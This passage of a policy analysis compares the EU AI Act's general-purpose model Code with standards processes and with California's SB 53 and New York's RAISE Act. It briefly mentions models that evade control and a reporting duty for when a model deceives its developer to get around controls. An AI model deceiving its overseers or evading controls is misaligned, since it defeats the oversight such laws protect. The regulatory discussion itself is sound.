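No such standard seems to be on its way. The Act allows for one, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* mentions general-purpose models alongside high-risk systems. But the European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, such as human oversight and data quality, and all ten concern AI systems and their providers. It says the standards in development focus on high-risk systems, and there is no sign that it had requested one for models by December 2026.

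If the Commission did request a standard, the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would write it. CEN and CENELEC already have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society and join through national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* describes a six-step process that includes drafting, an enquiry and a formal vote. The Commission then reviews the finished standard, and the presumption of conformity applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

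The drawback is that standards take a long time to write. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. More than four years later, they adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measures included asking a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. At that pace, a standard for models requested in early 2027 would arrive in the 2030s, although starting from the Code could save time.

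A standard would not be more democratic either. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has raised questions about the transparency of JTC 21. The Commission had told a complainant that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the committee's minutes with the public. The Code's drafters at least published three drafts and explained most of their changes.

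If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" by implementing act, for models as well as for high-risk systems. Companies that followed these specifications would also gain a presumption of conformity, while others would have to justify their own methods as at least equivalent. This could give much of the Safety chapter a firmer legal basis without new legislation, but the Commission would first have to request a standard.

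### Testing the arguments for a soft approach

Supporters of codes say that experts can write them faster than legislators can write laws. The Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and the Code took about one. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025. It is the only amendment to either the Act or the Code since the Code came out.

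The amendment is best known for postponing rules, which is easier than writing them, but it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Its recitals list data cleaning, refusal training and content filters among the possible safeguards. Legislators can evidently agree quickly on a fairly technical rule when the harm is obvious and hardly anyone will defend it. They would have found it much harder to agree on tests for loss of control in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation.

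The amendment also provides the best evidence in the Code's favour. The European Parliament and Council delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 because standards and other guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. They left the duties on general-purpose models in force. Providers of those models already had a finished text on how to comply, so they could not complain that guidance was late. There were other reasons to treat models differently, since their duties affect far fewer companies and do not depend on national authorities, but without the Code, lawmakers could more easily have postponed those duties too.

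If the Safety chapter had been part of the Act, its opponents could also have tried to weaken it during these negotiations.

Company acceptance is an advantage because the AI Office receives Frameworks and Model Reports without having to force companies to hand them over. But needing that acceptance gives companies leverage, since they can threaten not to sign a code but can't opt out of a law. In 2025 the law firm Slaughter and May noted that a number of large providers had said they would not sign the second draft.

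The EU's earlier codes give reasons for both hope and caution. According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), critics faulted the 2018 code on disinformation for lacking enforcement, and a stronger version followed in 2022. Twitter left it in May 2023.

Critics are right that companies can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but refusing does not remove their duties under Article 55. The complaint that the Code can be weakened quietly is more serious. MEPs objected that the last changes were made without consulting Parliament, and signatories and officials discussed the marginal-risk clauses among themselves. Legislators can weaken a statute too, but they have to vote on it, and anyone can compare the old and new texts.

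Uncertain enforcement is only a partial reason to put the Code's rules in the Act. The open letter that Uuk describes asked EU leaders to fully enforce both the Act and the Code, but the Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking the Code. Moving the rules into the Act would fix that, but it would not provide staff to check compliance. The people who drafted the Safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. The safety unit had 38 in July 2026.

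The amendment requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to later budgets. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The criticism of the pace is a little unfair because, according to Mätzler, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so.

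### What California and New York put in statute

Two American states have passed laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 and largely follows California's law.

| | The Code's Safety chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where necessary | Company must publish it, with redactions | Company must publish it, with redactions |
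| Outside evaluation | Required, with exemptions | Company describes how it uses outsiders | Similar to California |
| Model with unacceptable risk | Company must not go ahead | No such rule | No such rule |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | None for breaking the Code alone | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

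California's fines under SB 53 are tiny for large developers and far below the EU's limit. But California, unlike the Commission, can fine these developers simply for failing to follow their own frameworks. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company can still reduce its legal exposure by promising less, because California sets no minimum standard for tests or safeguards.

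SB 53 also protects whistleblowers more firmly than the Code, which lets companies choose whether to promise not to retaliate. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety and report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has not broken the law.

The Californian law covers developers once they start training a frontier model. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law therefore avoids much of the dispute over whether the EU's rules apply before release, though a summary contains much less than a Model Report.

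In other ways the state laws are narrower. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Alder, the invented model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would be in the EU's top tier but outside SB 53. The law deals with catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, but not the manipulation of large populations, and it does not require companies to search for risks to fundamental rights.

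The Code and California's law each require companies to report some incidents that the other may not. Under the Code, Larch's company had five days to report the theft of its model's weights. In California, the theft would count as a critical safety incident only if it led to a death or injury. But California requires a report, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Under the Code, this could be a near miss that the company need not report separately.

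New York also shows that a rule written into a bill can be removed before the bill becomes law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments the governor negotiated before signing removed that prohibition. The state did create an office within its financial regulator that can write detailed rules and update the requirements without returning to the legislature each time.

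The case for legislation in the EU is strongest for rules that will not go out of date. A duty to publish a Framework and follow it, a ban on retaliation, and a requirement to report stolen weights would make as much sense in ten years as they do now, and they address some of the Code's weakest points. Methods for drawing out a model's abilities change too quickly for a statute, and the Code handles them well.

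Moving even a few rules into the Act would require the Commission to propose another amendment. Parliament and the member states could then reopen Article 55, and companies that lobbied for a delay in 2025 would have another chance to get one.
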